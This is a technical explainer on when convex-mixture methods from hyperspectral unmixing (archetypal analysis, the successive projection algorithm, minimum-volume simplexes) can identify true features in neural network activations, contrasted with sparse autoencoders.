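# When convex-mixture decompositions can recover the true features in neural network activations: lessons from simplex unmixing

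## Unmixing and the search for features in activations

A convex-mixture decomposition describes every item in a data set as a weighted average of a few fixed points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Remote sensing has long used such decompositions for unmixing, which means working out which materials cover a patch of ground from the blended light a camera records. Interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks compute internally, has a similar problem. At each layer, a network represents each piece of text or patch of image it processes as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Researchers want to split that vector into features, the separate pieces of information that the network has combined in it. In both fields, researchers observe only the mixtures, and the central question is when the mixtures are enough to determine their components.

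### Pixels and activations as mixtures

A hyperspectral camera records, for every pixel, how much light comes back in each of several hundred narrow bands of wavelength. That list of numbers is the pixel's spectrum. From an aircraft or a satellite, one pixel often covers more than one material, and its spectrum blends theirs. Take a pixel that covers soil, water and vegetation. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the spectra of the three pure materials, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ the fractions of the pixel's area that they occupy. The linear mixing model is then

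x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃, with every s ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1.

With the three spectra as the columns of a matrix A, this shortens to x = As. Remote sensing researchers call each pure spectrum an endmember and each share an abundance. If soil reflects 30% of the light in some band, water 2% and vegetation 50%, a pixel that is 60% soil, 10% water and 30% vegetation reflects 33.2%. Unmixing is the inverse problem of estimating A, and a separate s for every pixel, from thousands of observed x.

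Gimenez Zapiola, Boselli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyper-spectral Unmixing algorithms for remote compositional surface mapping* that mixing is linear where materials lie in separate patches, so that light strikes only one material before the sensor blends the signals. The linear model does not hold where grains mix at microscopic scale or light bounces off several materials before reaching the sensor. Critics of the sum-to-one rule note that a scene may contain a material nobody has counted and that one material's spectrum can vary from place to place, so many algorithms drop the rule.

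The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of three points that do not lie on one line is a triangle, and the hull of four points that do not lie in one plane is a tetrahedron. Both are examples of a simplex, the convex hull of affinely independent points, meaning that no point lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Every pixel of the soil, water and vegetation scene is therefore a point in a triangle in a space of several hundred dimensions. The corners of the triangle are the endmembers, and the abundances are the pixel's coordinates within it.

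To apply the model to a network, let x be an activation, the columns of A the candidate features, and s the share of each feature. An activation for a patch of fur might lie between a rabbit corner and a dog corner. A pixel's shares sum to one because the pixel has a fixed area. Activations have no area, so the constraint needs another justification. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, finds one in the attention head, a component of the transformer, which is the standard architecture for language models and many image models. An attention head gathers information from other positions in the input by averaging vectors from them with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so its output is always a convex combination of those vectors. A layer's activations still need not form a single fixed simplex, because the averaged vectors change with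 the input and each layer adds the outputs of many heads.

Most interpretability researchers use a different decomposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned list of vectors. The list is a dictionary and each vector in it an atom. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the reconstruction is

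x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where the d's are the atoms, b is a fixed offset, and the z's are coefficients that the SAE computes from x. The coefficients are nonnegative and mostly zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, either with a penalty on large coefficients or with a cap on how many may be nonzero. Nothing makes them sum to one. Behind the design stands the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network stores each concept as a direction and adds up the few directions that apply to the input at hand.

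### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Suppose the linear mixing model holds exactly, without noise, and an analyst finds three vectors whose weighted averages reproduce every pixel. They need not be soil, water and vegetation. Let c be the average of the true corners, and push each corner away from c by some factor t greater than one:

a′ₖ = c + t(aₖ − c).

Every pixel still has valid abundances in the larger triangle, given by s′ₖ = sₖ/t + (1 − 1/t)/3. They are nonnegative, sum to one, and reproduce x exactly. With t = 2.5, the pixel of 60% soil, 10% water and 30% vegetation becomes 44%, 24% and 32% of three spectra that belong to no material on the ground. Both triangles, and infinitely many others, fit the data with zero error.

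In remote sensing, a surface cannot reflect a negative amount of light, which rules out some of the simplexes that would otherwise fit the data. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that many solutions still remain, because any simplex that encloses the data and stays within the region of nonnegative spectra fits perfectly. Activations can have negative entries, so even this limit does not apply to them.

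Sparsity alone does not close the gap. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct cv, where v is a unit vector and c > 0. It can use one atom equal to v, or it can use the two atoms (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, each with coefficient c/√2, where w is any unit vector orthogonal to v. The w parts cancel, so if the SAE only limits the number of active atoms and the limit allows both, neither solution incurs any loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this ambiguity in ten language models. A few very large activation values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, and different training runs reconstructed that direction from different sets of atoms.

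Korznikov and colleagues tested the link between fit and recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The triangle is logically the stronger case, because a fit of 71% is far from perfect, but this experiment also shows that recovery can fail even when the researcher has set the number of atoms and the sparsity correctly.

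A good fit does not guarantee identifiability, which Fu and colleagues define for data produced by true factors, A and the abundances, that satisfy a stated condition. A criterion, such as an optimisation problem, is used to estimate these factors. The model is identifiable under that condition if every optimal estimate equals the true factors, apart from the order and scale of the columns. The sum-to-one rule fixes the scale, so only the order remains undetermined. Identifiability depends on the criterion as well as the model, because the same data can have a unique solution under one criterion and many under another. The conditions are also hard to check, as Fu and colleagues concede, because they concern the hidden factors rather than the observed data.

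More data cannot replace identifiability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same atoms as one trained on all of it, but they have to assume identifiability separately, in addition to enough data and successful training.

### Three meanings of "true feature"

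So far, "true" has referred to the quantity that produced the data, such as the share of soil in a pixel, which we can call the generator's variable. Researchers can test for it when they build the data themselves. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made collages of four objects each, passed them through image models, and checked whether each kind of object had a single coefficient that crossed a threshold when that object was present.

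A network might not use a quantity that shaped its input, and it may compute with a variable that matches nothing in the outside world. Recovering the network's own variables is therefore a separate goal from recovering the quantities that shaped its input. To test for the network's variables, the same researchers compared atoms with the weight vectors that an image classifier's last layer uses to score each class. The test is fair but narrow, because it covers only the final step of the computation.

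The third meaning is the recurring atom, one that reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random initialization. To test for this, they match the atoms of the two dictionaries and measure how similar the matched atoms are. This test is the easiest to run on a real model because it doesn't require knowing the true features.

A pattern can recur on every run without being a real ingredient of the data. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same answer each time. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, considered its results on six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers. The first four patterns matched no real or even imaginable head, and some included a negative distance between two points on the head.

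An atom's influence on the network's output is not a reliable guide either. Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much a model's predictions worsened when they deleted each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 atoms had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. In the four models where they examined the damage more closely, between 88% and 100% of it came from the part of each atom that lay outside the dominant direction, which other atoms had been cancelling. Much of the apparent importance therefore came from how the SAE's atoms offset one another, so the ranking does not show that the network relies on features that SAEs find only by luck.

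SAEs also reach good reconstruction before their atoms recur across runs. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) reconstructed activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. But for one SAE type on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the atoms at 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token run, compared with 29% at 50 million.

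Unmixing theorems are about the variable that generated the data. When a theorem applies and the computation finds the optimum, repeated runs will recover the same answer because the optimum is unique. However, getting the same answer repeatedly does not show that these conditions hold, and no unmixing theorem establishes that a network uses what the analyst has recovered.

### Directions and points

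An SAE uses a direction dictionary, whose atoms are directions with coefficients that can grow without limit. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAE reconstructions lie in a cone, the set of all nonnegative combinations of the atoms (measured from the offset b, where there is one). The linear mixing model uses a point dictionary, which averages fixed points with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so its reconstructions lie in a bounded polytope, the convex hull of those points.

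The choice between directions and points affects what a feature means. If a feature is a direction, doubling its coefficient doubles the amount of the feature, but if it is a point, an activation can at most reach that point. Fel and colleagues apply this to steering, which means altering an activation to change a model's behaviour. They conclude that if concepts are points, pushing an activation along a fixed direction eventually overshoots, whereas moving it towards the point ends when it gets there.

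A cone can sometimes be cut down to a simplex. Suppose some vector u has a positive inner product with every atom, and x = Σ sₖaₖ with nonnegative sₖ. Divide x by its own inner product with u:

x/(u·x) = Σ rₖ · aₖ/(u·aₖ), where rₖ = sₖ(u·aₖ)/(u·x).

The new weights rₖ sum to one. The division moves each data point along its ray onto a flat slice of the cone, and this slice is a simplex if the atoms are linearly independent. Fu and colleagues do this for nonnegative data by dividing each spectrum by the sum of its entries, so u is the vector of ones. They warn that the step fails if atoms have negative entries. Another u may still work then, but only if all the atoms lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

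Subtracting the mean, a routine step before fitting, can rule this out. Suppose the data fill a triangle with mean m = Σ pₖaₖ, where the average abundances pₖ are all positive. After subtraction the corners are aₖ − m, and Σ pₖ(aₖ − m) = 0. No u can then have a positive inner product with all three corners, because a positively weighted sum of positive numbers cannot be zero. The origin is now inside the triangle, so nonnegative combinations of the corners cover the whole plane. Subtracting the mean does not harm a point dictionary, because it shifts all the corners equally and leaves the abundances unchanged. The archetypal SAE, a variant whose atoms must lie in the hull of the data, still counts as a direction dictionary here because its coefficients need not sum to one and it was introduced on standardised data, which has its mean at the origin.

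### Archetypal analysis

The classical point dictionary comes from Cutler and Breiman. Their starting point was a problem in air pollution: computer simulations of ozone ran so slowly that a project could model only a few days, and someone had to choose days that would represent the rest. Archetypal analysis describes data points x₁, …, xₙ by p archetypes z₁, …, zₚ, under two equations:

xᵢ ≈ Σₖ αᵢₖzₖ, with αᵢₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ αᵢₖ = 1

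zₖ = Σⱼ βₖⱼxⱼ, with βₖⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ βₖⱼ = 1

The first equation is the linear mixing model, and the fit minimises its total squared error over all the α's and β's. The second equation keeps every archetype inside the hull of the data, which excludes the inflated triangles and explains why archetypal heads look like heads. Cutler and Breiman prove that a best set of two or more archetypes can always be found on the boundary of the hull, so the method in effect describes data by their extremes.

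Archetypal analysis keeps its archetypes inside the hull of the observed data, so it cannot recover a corner that no sample reaches. If soil never fills more than 80% of any pixel in a scene, the soil archetype will include other materials. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (2013) also notes that the true archetypes may lie outside the observed hull, and that finding them there requires strong further assumptions. The optimisation problem is also nonconvex, as Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally best, and different starting points can lead to different solutions.

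### What recovery requires

Recovery guarantees require assumptions beyond the model x = As. *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual assumptions in remote sensing, including a known number of endmembers, linearly independent spectra and no noise. Six assumptions matter when applying these guarantees to activations.

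- **A known number of vertices.** Remote-sensing analysts often have to estimate it. For a network nobody knows the number of features, and researchers choose the size of the dictionary.
- **Affine independence.** A space of d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 affinely independent points. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B activations of 2,304 dimensions, where a simplex can have no more than 2,305 corners.
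- **Linear mixing.** Bhalla and colleagues found that a language model arranges colours on a curved surface with hue running in a circle. Every point of a circle is an extreme point of its hull, so no short list of corners generates it exactly.
- **One mixture at a time.** A pixel has one set of shares. An activation may be a sum of several averages, one for the kind of animal, say, and one for its colour.
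- **Wide enough spread.** If every sample is a nearly even blend, the data huddle in the middle of the simplex and reveal little about its corners. The simplest remedy is a pure sample of each ingredient; a weaker condition can suffice for an analyst who looks for the smallest simplex around the data.
- **Low noise.** The usual score can flatter a fit badly here. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, and left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

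## Theory: recovery when some samples are pure

If one pixel in a scene contains only soil, its spectrum is the soil spectrum, and the analyst only needs to identify that pixel. Separability is the assumption that every ingredient has at least one such pure sample. In the notation x = As, this means that for each k, some sample has sₖ = 1 and every other share equal to zero.

### Why pure samples suffice

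Take noiseless, separable data with affinely independent corners a₁, …, aᵣ. Three steps prove that the data determine the corners.

1. Every sample is a weighted average of the corners, so the hull of the data lies inside the true simplex.
2. Every corner is itself a sample, so the hull of the data contains all the corners and, with them, every weighted average of the corners. The hull of the data is therefore the whole simplex.
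3. A simplex has only one set of corners. Affine independence makes each point's shares unique, and the shares of aₖ are all zero except the k-th. Shares cannot be negative, so points can average to a zero share of some ingredient only if each of them has a zero share of it. Any points that average to aₖ must therefore all equal aₖ.

The features are exactly the samples that no weighted average of different samples can reproduce. The analyst can then find the shares by solving linear equations.

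Inflated triangles, like those in the soil, water and vegetation example, still fit separable data perfectly. Requiring the corners to be samples rules them out, because the pure samples are the only r samples that enclose all the others.

Fu and colleagues describe how to find the pure samples directly, by checking whether each sample is a weighted average of the others. For N samples, this means solving N optimisation problems, each with N − 1 unknown weights. A hyperspectral image can have a million pixels, so practical algorithms use faster methods.

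### Pure pixels and anchor words

Remote sensing researchers were using the pure-pixel assumption well before it had a general name, separability. In 2003, Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, asked when a table of nonnegative numbers has only one factorisation into nonnegative parts. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, credit them with introducing separability to research on nonnegative matrix factorisation. Donoho and Stodden needed more than pure samples, because their criterion allows any nonnegative vectors as corners. Fu and colleagues summarise the extra condition as requiring every ingredient to have a zero in some measurement, and different ingredients to have their zeros in different measurements.

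Topic modeling treats a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical word frequencies. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) describes two forms of the purity assumption in this setting. The first is that some documents are pure, meaning that they discuss only one topic. The second concerns pure words, now usually called anchor words, which appear in only one topic. Arora and colleagues built topic-modeling algorithms on the anchor-word assumption.

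In a network, the counterpart of a pure document is an activation that contains only one feature. The counterpart of an anchor word is a neuron, a single entry of the activation vector, that only one feature affects. A network could have either without the other. The anchor-word approach also requires nonnegative entries, but activations can have negative entries, so the pure activation is the relevant case here.

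*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) places separability at the strong end of a range of conditions on how widely samples spread.

### The successive projection algorithm

The best-known shortcut is the successive projection algorithm (SPA), which picks the corners one at a time:

1. Choose the longest sample, meaning the one with the greatest Euclidean norm.
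2. Subtract from every sample its component along the chosen one. The chosen sample becomes zero.
3. Repeat on what is left until r samples have been chosen.

The longest sample is pure because averaging cannot increase length:

‖Σ sₖaₖ‖ ≤ Σ sₖ‖aₖ‖ ≤ maxₖ ‖aₖ‖.

If the corners are linearly independent, any mixture of them is strictly shorter than the longest corner. The subtraction in step 2 is linear, so each sample's remainder is still an average of the corners' remainders, with the same shares. The chosen corner is now at zero and the other corners' remainders are still linearly independent, so the argument applies again. Gillis and Vavasis complete the proof by induction. They also note that SPA has no settings to tune, takes time proportional to the number of samples, and does not need nonnegative data.

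Suppose the true corners are a = (3, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 0) and c = (1, 1, 2), and that all three occur in the data. Their lengths are 3, 2 and about 2.45, so SPA picks a first. Removing the component along a sets every first coordinate to zero. This leaves b unchanged, with length 2, and turns c into (0, 1, 2), with length about 2.24, so SPA picks c next. It picks b last and has then recovered all three corners exactly.

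Now suppose c never occurs alone and its purest sample is

d = 0.6c + 0.4a = (1.8, 0.6, 1.2).

SPA again begins with a. The remainder of d is (0, 0.6, 1.2), with length 1.34, so this time SPA picks b second and d third. It returns a, b and d, and after three steps every remainder is zero. Nothing in the output shows that the third feature is a mixture. If all the samples lie in the triangle with corners a, b and d, the reconstruction is also perfect, with nonnegative shares that sum to one. A sample that is really 30% c, 20% a and 50% b comes out as half d and half b, with no share of a.

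A later check can sometimes catch the mistake by finding a sample outside the returned triangle. An even mixture of b and c, for example, lies outside it and would need a share of −⅓ of a. But if no sample lies outside, no analysis of these samples can reveal the error, because they would look the same if d were the true corner. This could easily happen with features that occur together. If a network had one feature for rabbits and another for fur, and no image showed a rabbit without fur, SPA could at best return a compound of the two.

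SPA also depends on the shares in each sample summing to at most one. Gillis and Vavasis allow sums below one, as in a pixel in shadow. In an SAE's direction dictionary, a and c could both be fully present in one sample, giving (4, 1, 2). This vector has length 4.58, so SPA would choose it before a or c.

SPA also needs the corners to be linearly independent. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, point out that it cannot find more corners than the rank of A, so it finds only two corners of a triangle in a plane. Subtracting the mean from the activations creates this problem because it makes the corners linearly dependent. A version by Arora and colleagues avoids the problem by shifting all the data after the first pick so that the chosen corner is at the origin, instead of projecting. It can find one more corner than the rank.

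### Noise and outliers

With noise, SPA can only return samples close to the corners. Let ε be an upper limit on the length of the noise vector in any sample, K the length of the longest corner, and σ the smallest singular value of A, which is near zero when the corners are nearly linearly dependent. Gillis and Vavasis prove that if

ε < σ · min(1/(2√(r − 1)), 1/4) / (1 + 80K²/σ²),

then SPA returns r samples, one for each true corner, and each lies within ε(1 + 80K²/σ²) of its corner.

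For a, b and c above, K is 3 and σ is about 1.52. The guarantee then covers noise up to about 0.0012, on vectors of length 2 to 3, and allows an error of up to 314 times the noise. SPA usually does better than this worst case. But Barbarino and Gillis constructed data for which the error grows with K²/σ² whenever there are three or more corners, so a better proof cannot remove that dependence. Running SPA twice helps, using the first result to rescale the data so that the estimated corners become perpendicular and equally long. The error bound then grows only with K/σ.

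This bound is hard to meet for large dictionaries. The permitted noise shrinks as r grows, even when the corners are perpendicular and equally long, and many features with similar directions would make σ small. Fu and colleagues note that SPA's errors also accumulate, because a poor early pick distorts every later projection.

SPA picks the longest sample first, so it can pick a single corrupted sample. Gillis and Vavasis suggest picking some extra samples, fitting the shares, and keeping the r picks with the largest shares across the whole data set, since a real ingredient also appears in other samples and an isolated outlier does not. Language models probably need this precaution, because the very large activation values that Delisle and Tan studied would make SPA pick the samples that contain them early, whether or not those samples are pure.

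Two other remote sensing algorithms rely on the same assumption. N-FINDR looks for the r samples whose simplex has the largest volume, starting from an arbitrary set and swapping in other samples whenever a swap increases the volume. With separable data, the pure samples give the largest volume because every other candidate simplex fits inside theirs. Vertex component analysis (VCA) takes a random direction perpendicular to the corners it has already found and picks the sample that reaches furthest along it. On noiseless data that sample is a corner, but when two corners reach almost equally far, a little noise can make a mixture of them reach further than both. Squared length is strictly convex, so mixtures of two equally long corners are shorter than either corner, which gives SPA a margin that VCA lacks. Gillis and Vavasis describe VCA as not robust to noise.

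VCA can return different results on different runs, so users may keep the run with the best reconstruction or the largest volume. SPA is deterministic, so if it returns d instead of c, it does so on every run.

### One feature with two ends

An analyst who doubts that the data contain pure samples can look for the smallest simplex that encloses the data, whose corners need not be samples. Lin and colleagues prove that this doesn't help when there are only two ingredients.

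With two features, the simplex is a line segment, and each sample is x = αa₁ + (1 − α)a₂ for some α between 0 and 1. A segment on the same line with ends at α = β₂ and α = β₁, where β₂ ≤ β₁, encloses the data if every sample's α lies between β₂ and β₁. Its length is proportional to β₁ − β₂, so the shortest enclosing segment runs from the smallest α in the data to the largest. This matches the true segment only if the smallest α is 0 and the largest is 1, which means the data include a pure sample of each feature.

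Suppose a network places product reviews on an axis from wholly negative to wholly positive, and the reviews in the data run from 20% to 90% positive. The smallest segment containing the data ends at the 20% and 90% reviews, so a review that is 55% positive is estimated as 50%, and one that is 30% positive is estimated as 14%. The analyst recovers the axis and the order of the reviews along it, but not the true ends or shares.

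Nonnegative data would not remove the need for pure samples. Gillis and Rajkó show that a nonnegative factorisation with two ingredients is unique exactly when each ingredient has a pure sample and a measurement that registers it but not the other. With three or more ingredients, mixtures that spread widely enough can determine the corners of the smallest simplex even without pure samples, so fitting the smallest simplex is hardest for a two-ended feature.

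### What a pure activation would be

A pixel is pure when one material covers it. The closest equivalent for an attention head is when it gives all its weight to one position. Its output is then the vector from that position, but this vector changes with the input, so it doesn't give a fixed corner of the simplex. A pure activation of a whole layer would have to contain only one feature, but the same vector may also need to carry the current word, its position, its grammatical role and the subject of the passage.

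For an SAE, a pure sample would have a single active atom. Such samples can be rare even when activations are sparse. If about 20 of 3,200 directions are active at a time, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations, and each has the same independent chance of being active, only about one sample in 80 billion would contain a given direction alone. A data set of 500 million tokens, the size Ghosh and colleagues used, would almost certainly have no pure sample of that direction.

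Lin and colleagues measure a sample's purity by the length of its share vector, which runs from 1/√r for an even blend of all r ingredients to 1 for a pure sample. The 60/40 mixture d scores 0.72, and an even blend of 20 features scores 0.22. Computing this score for real activations requires knowing the true corners, which the researcher is trying to find.

Measuring purity with fitted corners instead of the true ones is circular. SPA uses the samples it picks as corners, so each has a 100% share of itself, and d would be 1 whether or not those samples are pure. In an SAE, the number of active atoms depends on the cap or penalty the researcher chose, so a concentrated code is evidence of purity only if we have an independent reason to trust the dictionary.

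### Corners of the hull in high dimensions

In hundreds of dimensions, almost every sample can be a corner of the convex hull, so an extreme sample is not necessarily a pure one. Being a corner is more informative in a plane, where few of thousands of samples lie on the outer edge.

Bárány and Füredi (1988) studied n points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As Bárány (2001) restates their result, as d grows, the probability that every point is a corner of their convex hull tends to one if n is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if n is above d·2^(d/2). These are limits, but they give a sense of scale. For d = 100, the lower threshold is about 11 trillion points.

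Above the upper threshold, nearly all points, but not all, are still corners. *Random convex hulls in high dimension* (Bonnet, 2020) shows that the hull fills a negligible part of the ball until n reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is 10^100 for d = 100. Until then, a new point almost always lands outside the hull and becomes a corner. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, also need exponentially many samples before new points fall inside.

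Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this on real activations. They passed ImageNet photographs through ResNet18, an image classifier, and kept a random subset of each activation's 512 numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 the figure was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Using all 512 could not raise this figure, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any subset of coordinates. The paper quotes Bárány and Füredi's threshold as the point at which new samples start to fall inside the hull, which is far too low, but correcting this strengthens the paper's argument.

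In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected that activations have far fewer real degrees of freedom than coordinates. In small image classifiers with 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, a nonlinear autoencoder compressed the activations to four to eight numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images did lie inside the convex hull of the training data.

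That result is relevant to whether networks interpolate, but it doesn't make being an extreme point a sign that a sample is pure. The compression is nonlinear, so an average in the compressed space is not an average of activations. In Bonnasse-Gahot's illustration, two neurons respond to one varying quantity, and their activations trace a curve. Points on the curve between two training samples lie off the straight line that joins them. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, the number of samples needed for interpolation likewise depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve.

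Noiseless, separable data have exactly r corners in a space of any dimension, so high dimension alone does not create all these corners. A hull with a few dozen corners around millions of activations would therefore be strong evidence for a simplex with pure samples. But noise turns interior points into corners by pushing samples outwards in every direction. Even without noise, many mixtures of several hundred ingredients can be corners of their own hull. Pure and mixed samples then both turn up as corners, so being a corner hardly distinguishes them. Cutler and Breiman's theorem that archetypes can always lie on the boundary is therefore little reassurance in high dimensions.

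Remote sensing analysts reduce the problem by first projecting the data onto r dimensions, which removes most of the noise when a scene has ten materials. For a network with thousands of features, the projected data would still have thousands of dimensions.

Unlike an analyst with a finished image, interpretability researchers can give the network new inputs and look for a purer sample. A new activation is evidence against a supposed corner only if it lies beyond that corner by more than the noise, since almost any new activation will be outside the old hull. In the example, a sample with 80% c and 20% a would show that d is a mixture. If the search finds no purer sample, d may be pure, or the network may never represent c without a.

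## Theory: recovery without pure samples, by the smallest enclosing simplex

If no pixel contains only soil, the soil spectrum lies outside the data, and an algorithm that picks its corners from the pixels cannot find it. In 1994 Craig, a remote sensing researcher, proposed enclosing the pixels in the smallest possible simplex and taking its corners as the spectra of the materials. Fu and colleagues recount that many experiments supported this method, but no one proved it until 2015, when two groups showed that it works if the pixels are spread widely enough. One of the groups, Lin and colleagues, gave a geometric proof.

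### The smallest simplex

Let b₁, …, bᵣ be candidate corners for r features. The minimum-volume criterion is

minimise vol(conv{b₁, …, bᵣ}) subject to every sample lying in conv{b₁, …, bᵣ},

where conv means the convex hull. The volume depends only on the edges that meet at one corner. If B is the matrix with columns b₁ − bᵣ, …, bᵣ₋₁ − bᵣ, then

vol = √det(BᵀB) / (r − 1)!

For two features this is the length of a segment, and for three it is the area of a triangle.

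The criterion rules out the inflated triangles that fit the soil, water and vegetation scene perfectly. Multiplying every corner's distance from the centre by t multiplies the volume by t^(r−1), so the triangle with t = 2.5 has 6.25 times the true area.

Many papers minimise det(AᵀA) instead, where the columns of A are the corners. This determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the simplex formed by the corners and the origin. On noiseless data, minimising it gives the same answer, provided the flat containing the data misses the origin. Subtracting the mean makes that flat pass through the origin, so det(AᵀA) is zero for every candidate. The edge formula still works because shifting all the corners equally leaves the edges unchanged.

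Without noise, only the shares determine whether the criterion succeeds, even if the spectra are nearly alike. Lin and colleagues prove this by noting that the linear map from shares to spectra multiplies all the relevant volumes by the same factor, so the smallest simplex in one space corresponds to the smallest in the other. They can therefore analyze the problem in the space of share vectors, where the true corners are (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on.

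### How widely the samples must spread

Lin and colleagues measure a sample's purity by the length of its share vector, and they use this length to define two measures for a whole data set.

- ρ is the length of the longest share vector in the data, so it describes the purest sample.
- γ is the largest number, up to one, such that the hull of the data's share vectors contains every possible share vector of length γ or less. It describes how far the data spread towards all the features.

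γ never exceeds ρ, and γ = 1 means that every feature has a pure sample. The two can be far apart. In a scene with pure soil and pure water where vegetation never covers more than half of any pixel, ρ is 1 but γ is at most 0.61.

The squared length of a share vector equals 1/r plus its squared distance from the even blend of all the features. Share vectors up to a small maximum length therefore fill a ball around the even blend. When the maximum reaches 1/√(r − 1), the ball first touches each face of the simplex, at the even blend of the r − 1 features whose corners lie on that face. At larger maximums, the faces cut off parts of the ball, leaving a simplex with rounded corners.

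This length is the threshold in both of Lin and colleagues' main theorems, which apply to three or more features:

- **Necessary condition.** If the true simplex is the unique smallest one around the data, then ρ > 1/√(r − 1).
- **Sufficient condition.** If γ > 1/√(r − 1), then the true simplex is the unique smallest one around the data.

To prove the necessary condition, suppose that ρ is at or below the threshold. All the samples then lie in a ball inside the true simplex. A smallest simplex around that ball encloses the samples and is no larger than the true simplex, and the same holds however it is rotated about the centre of the ball. Infinitely many simplexes therefore enclose the samples without being larger than the true one, so the true simplex cannot be the unique smallest.

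The proof of the sufficient condition starts from the classical result that the smallest simplexes around a ball are the regular ones whose faces all touch it. In share space, the true simplex is regular, and its faces all touch the ball of threshold size. When γ is above the threshold, the hull of the data contains this ball, so any simplex around the data also encloses the ball and cannot be smaller than the true simplex.

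Rotated copies of the true simplex have the same volume and also enclose the ball, but only the true simplex encloses the whole hull. The hull contains points slightly outside the ball in every direction except at the r points where the ball touches the true faces. A rotated copy has at least one face that touches the ball somewhere else, and this face cuts off the hull points just beyond it.

The threshold falls as features are added, from 0.71 for three features to 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. With a hundred features, a perfectly uniform blend already has length 0.10, so almost any data set meets the necessary condition. The sufficient condition is stricter because it applies to every direction. A lemma in the same paper implies that, to meet it, each feature must have a share above 2/r in at least one sample, which is 67% for three features, 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. These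 shares are well below the 100% that a pure sample requires, but exceeding them is not enough to meet the sufficient condition.

### A triangle that points the wrong way

Lin and colleagues study a special case in which the spread is easy to calculate. For every ordered pair of features i and j, the data contain a sample with a share α of feature i and 1 − α of feature j, where α is more than a half. With three features this gives six samples, two on each edge of the triangle. Their hull is the set of points in the triangle where no share exceeds α.

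At α = 2/3 the six samples form a regular hexagon. The true triangle and an upside-down copy of it both enclose the hexagon and have the same area, so minimizing area does not identify the true one. Here γ equals the threshold of 0.71.

The upside-down triangle has its edges where one share equals α, and its area is (3α − 1)² times the true area. Below α = 2/3 it is the smaller of the two. At α = 0.6 it has 64% of the true area, and its corners in terms of soil, water and vegetation are

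(0.6, 0.6, −0.2), (0.6, −0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

No material on the ground has any of these spectra, because each is a blend of two materials with some of the third subtracted. The fit is still perfect. For example, a pixel with 60% soil and 40% water is fitted as 75% of the first corner and 25% of the second, with no negative shares.

This data set also shows that a high ρ is not enough. At α = 0.6, the purest samples meet the necessary condition because ρ is 0.72, above the threshold. But γ is only 0.66, and the smallest enclosing triangle is still wrong.

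The result has a statistical explanation. Barbarino and colleagues note that the criterion gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if the shares follow a uniform Dirichlet distribution, meaning every point of the simplex is equally likely. The uniform density over a simplex of volume V is 1/V, so n independent samples have a likelihood of 1/Vⁿ if the simplex encloses them all, and zero otherwise. With six samples at α = 0.6, the upside-down triangle is about 15 times as likely as the true one. Under a uniform distribution, all the corners of a triangle would be unlikely to stay empty by chance. If two materials always mix to some extent, the corners are empty for a physical reason and the uniform distribution is the wrong assumption. Features in a network that tend to occur together would also violate it.

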